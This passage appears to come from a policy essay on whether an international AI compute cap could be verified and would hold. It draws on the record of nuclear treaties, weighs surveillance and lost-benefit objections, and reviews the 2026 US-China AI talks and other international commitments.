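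Four of these five agreements were still in force after ten years, which is better than the AI Futures Project expects of an AI agreement. One reason, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, is that binding treaties are comparatively hard to leave once leaders have committed to them and legislatures have ratified them. The ABM Treaty shaped American policy on missile defense for more than two decades. But a treaty can last without working well. The commission that the INF Treaty set up for disputes ultimately failed to resolve accusations of cheating.

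These are only a handful of well-known treaties, and AI would be a harder case than most of them. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither could easily have gained a decisive advantage by cheating. Their technical limits also didn't need constant revision, whereas a compute cap would have to be lowered repeatedly, and governments could refuse each time. A ten-year period would also include at least two American presidential elections. The Iran deal, which demanded more of one party than the older treaties did, lost American support at the first change of president. The 50 percent figure therefore seems reasonable, and perhaps optimistic, though the evidence would support a wide range of estimates.

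Expecting an agreement to collapse can also help cause the collapse. In the earlier example, if doubts about the future halved the value of keeping the agreement from 10 to 5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, inspectors would need an 83 percent chance of detecting cheating instead of 67 percent. But even with few secrets near the inspected sites, the inspecting state would want to break the agreement if the chance of detection were above about 13 percent. An agreement that worked when both sides trusted it to last would become impossible, even though nobody had cheated.

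Governments can address this by deciding in advance what happens if the deal ends. Plan A's arrangement for destroying data centers is an extreme version. Daley suggests milder penalties for breaches, such as extra inspections or suspended market access, so that the parties aren't limited to ignoring a violation or ending the agreement.

### Surveillance and lost benefits

Some opponents object to the limit even if states would keep to it, because they fear that tracking chips and checking workloads would let governments watch everyone who uses a computer. Astral Codex Ten replies that Plan A would mostly extend existing controls. The United States and China would tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers and then audit the sales. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies while others checked, so there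 would be no single global regulator, and data centers that serve customers would stay private.

This is a good answer for a high cap that applies to large data centers, because hardly anyone owns one. It becomes less convincing as the cap gets stricter. MIRI's low cap would cover single servers at some universities and might eventually reach home computers. MIRI's ban on research would intrude further by restricting what people may study and teach. The records could be misused under any cap, so domestic law would have to restrict who can see them and for what purpose.

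The other objection is that a limit would delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Plan A's supporters reply that people would still experience rapid change during a slowdown. They expect that even if AI stopped at its present level, the world would spend twenty years adapting to it, with effects on the scale of the internet's. They also estimate that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

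The point about existing models is sound, since businesses and hospitals are far from using everything today's AI can do. But existing models can't help people whose diseases only a better model could help cure, and nobody can estimate how many such people there would be. The cost estimate covers the checking equipment but not the benefits the limit prevents. The reply also works best if people can keep using most of the chips. As the previous section showed, those chips would make an open breakout fast, so leaving them in use preserves more of AI's benefits but weakens the protection the limit gives.

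### What governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and AI became a regular subject of their talks. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

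The September meeting in Washington had more concrete results. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they used different names for both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The difference is small, but a compute limit would require much more exact shared definitions.

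*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the U.S.-China alert channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A working channel could help two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't show either of them how much compute the other was using for training.

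The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports on a speech that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave on 10 November. He said the US and China would use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

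Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Bessent said afterward that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An outsider would find it very hard to verify this promise about conduct, because they would have to check whether a commander had made a decision or had only approved what a machine recommended.

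Trump's and Xi's public positions on AI differ. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the basic objection of a state that is ahead. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also described its dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

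China's statements are more favorable to an agreement, but they are weak evidence that it would accept inspectors, because a country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the race. China does not offer in any of them to limit its own training. It has also been building a separate network of AI partnerships, which Asia Times says included 28 countries by July.

Other governments have moved toward shared rules without the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a cap. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside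 testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He left the countries to decide what the framework would contain.

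None of these commitments includes a limit on training compute or a way for one state to verify what another is training. The Paris Call's outside testing comes closest to verification, but it covers models that developers choose to submit and can't reveal a hidden training run. Guterres's independent oversight might eventually include verification if states agreed.

The only compute restrictions between the United States and China are the export controls that the United States imposes on China. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that American officials kept these controls out of their September proposal. The United States then tightened them shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. China has strong reason to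 evade the controls because it never agreed to them and gets no matching restraint in return.
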